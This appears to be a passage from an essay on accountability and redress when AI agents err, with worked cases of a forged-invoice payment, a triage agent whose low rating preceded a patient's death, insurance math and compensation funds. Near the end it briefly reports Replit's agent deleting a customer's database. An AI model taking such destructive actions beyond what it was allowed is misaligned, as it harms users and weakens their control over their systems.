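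The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed authorizations, called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A user who is present signs the finished purchase. If the user will be absent, she signs constraints beforehand, such as a budget, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The seller's and payment firms' software must check that the purchase and payment meet her constraints before completing them. A language model must not run the screen on which she signs. AP2 recommends that mandates signed in advance last only long enough for the agent to complete its task.

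AP2 is designed for purchases, but its mandates could also apply to invoices. If the company had signed a mandate that named the supplier's old account, the software would have rejected the transfer to the fraudster. This check takes almost no time, although a person has to review more payments if the mandates are narrow. Like an approved list, a mandate fails if it names the fraudster's account. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes a similar point, that AP2 secures the transaction but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification does not cover how to resolve one.

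### Referral to a clinician

The hospital's agent can abstain and refer the patient to a clinician. But while a payment can be held safely during review, a patient can get worse as she waits. If the review takes two hours, she spends them at home, where the agent would have told her to stay. The hospital therefore needs a safe default for the wait. For example, the agent could tell patients with possible emergency symptoms to set out for the hospital unless a clinician calls first.

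*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions a chatbot called Mo. A physician has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, but if the patient has already read the reply, the rating can only lead to a quick correction. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), which tests a triage agent in simulations, recommends that a senior nurse confirm every case rated critical or high. That rule would not have helped the patient who died, because the agent gave her a low rating. The paper also proposes that staff reassess patients who wait too long, but a hospital could do that for her only if it kept track of people at home.

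A hospital cannot count on a model to abstain in the right cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises studies which found that abstention is almost unrelated to accuracy, and that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. A rule that triggers the referral would be safer than leaving the choice to the model.

Referral also has drawbacks. If the agent referred 2,000 of 10,000 patients and each review took five minutes, clinicians would spend about 167 hours on the reviews. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking a patient for more information from referring the patient to a clinician, and warns that inappropriate referrals can delay care. Asking about chest pain takes the agent seconds and may make the referral unnecessary. But no clinically validated standard exists for when a referral is appropriate.

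Clinicians may disagree with a model about whether to commit to a recommendation or defer. In one case from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), the model gave the urgency level that the test counted as correct, but a clinician thought it was too early to commit to one. In another, the clinician read the model's cautious answer as a deferral and thought the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation.

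Sending everyone to the emergency department would avoid these delays but overload it. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that AI tools already overstated urgency in 8% to 29% of cases and understated it in 2% to 17.2%. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. But the 17.2% figure comes from only 877 assessments, and by the rule of three, even seeing no serious adverse events in that many assessments would still be compatible with a true rate of 34 in 10,000.

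### Three ways to handle the $48,000

If the checks fail, someone has to bear the loss. The table compares the 24-hour hold with two forms of compensation: a fixed $5,000 payout for a broken promise and insurance that covers the whole sum.

| | Fraudster keeps | Company receives | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour hold, company notices in time | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 24-hour hold, company notices too late | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
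| Fixed payout of $5,000 | $48,000 | $5,000 | $43,000 |
| Full insurance | $48,000 | $48,000 | The premium |

Only the hold can keep the money from the fraudster. On average, it saves the company more than the fixed payout if the chance of noticing the fraud within a day is above 5,000/48,000, or about 10%.

A fixed payout, as in verifiable agent insurance, is quick to settle because nobody has to measure the loss. But the company would receive the same $5,000 if the agent had sent $200 to the wrong account, and nothing if the fraudster's account had been on the approved list. The payout also gives the provider limited reason to prevent such errors, since a violation that costs the company $48,000 costs the provider only about a tenth of that.

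Full insurance could cover the loss even if the agent broke no rule. An insurer spreads losses over many customers, so error rates are the right evidence for setting its premium, and it doesn't need to know whether a particular payment is wrong. The premium still depends on the reference class. If the insurer used the upper bound of 0.1% for all payments, the expected loss on a $48,000 payment would be $48. With the 5% bound for payments to new accounts, it would be $2,400. Either way, the insurer would want the company to make the $20 phone call that exposes a forged invoice.

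A fully insured company has little financial reason to make that call. With a $4,800 deductible, the call would be worth making whenever the chance of fraud was above 1 in 240, compared with about 1 in 2,400 without insurance. The insurer could instead refuse to pay unless the company had called, but resolving a claim would then require a record of whether someone called about that particular payment, so even this kind of insurance depends on evidence about the single case.

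### Compensation funds

Some losses fall outside both insurance and ordinary liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes for AI, modelled on those that protect bank deposits. AI companies would pay into a fund in advance, and riskier ones could pay more. The fund would compensate people who cannot recover damages in court because the harm was legally unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too expensive or complex. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour compulsory membership, because otherwise the least reliable companies would be the most likely to join.

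A forged invoice is a foreseeable risk, so the company would have a weak claim to such a fund. The patient's family would have a stronger claim, because proving that the advice caused her death may be too difficult or expensive.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi also discuss the drawbacks of existing compensation schemes. No-fault insurance pays quickly because nobody has to investigate how the harm occurred, but it encourages carelessness and usually covers only part of the loss. Letting the insurer recover its money from whoever was at fault reduces the carelessness but brings back the slow investigation. Victim compensation funds, like the one set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, are usually faster than courts but less public and transparent.

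### Explanation and correction after a death

Money can replace the patient's lost income and pay for her funeral and her children's care, but it does not help her family find out what happened. A compensation fund could make that harder. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe one proposal under which victims of self-driving car crashes who accept compensation would give up their right to sue. If a triage fund had the same rule, the family might have to choose between quick payment and a public hearing.

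Along with the money, the hospital could give the family an explanation: a record of the conversation, the set of urgency levels that included "emergency department", and the name of whoever decided that the agent should recommend the most probable level. The family could then challenge specific decisions instead of arguing about a 95% average, although this information would not prove that the advice caused her death.

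Replit offered several forms of redress for the deleted database. Besides the refund, its chief executive promised an investigation, according to NDTV. The company also said it was improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes protect later customers, and Lemkin could see that the company had acted on his complaint.

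*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that clinicians and patients have a defined way to report suspected errors, and that hospitals decide beforehand which events will suspend an AI system, such as one serious error attributable to it. The paper reports that the evidence it reviews does not yet include an evaluation of whether these measures reduce harm.

After the patient's death, the hospital could also search its records for other patients the agent told to stay at home even though their sets contained "emergency department". Some may have received that advice only hours earlier, and a nurse can still phone them.
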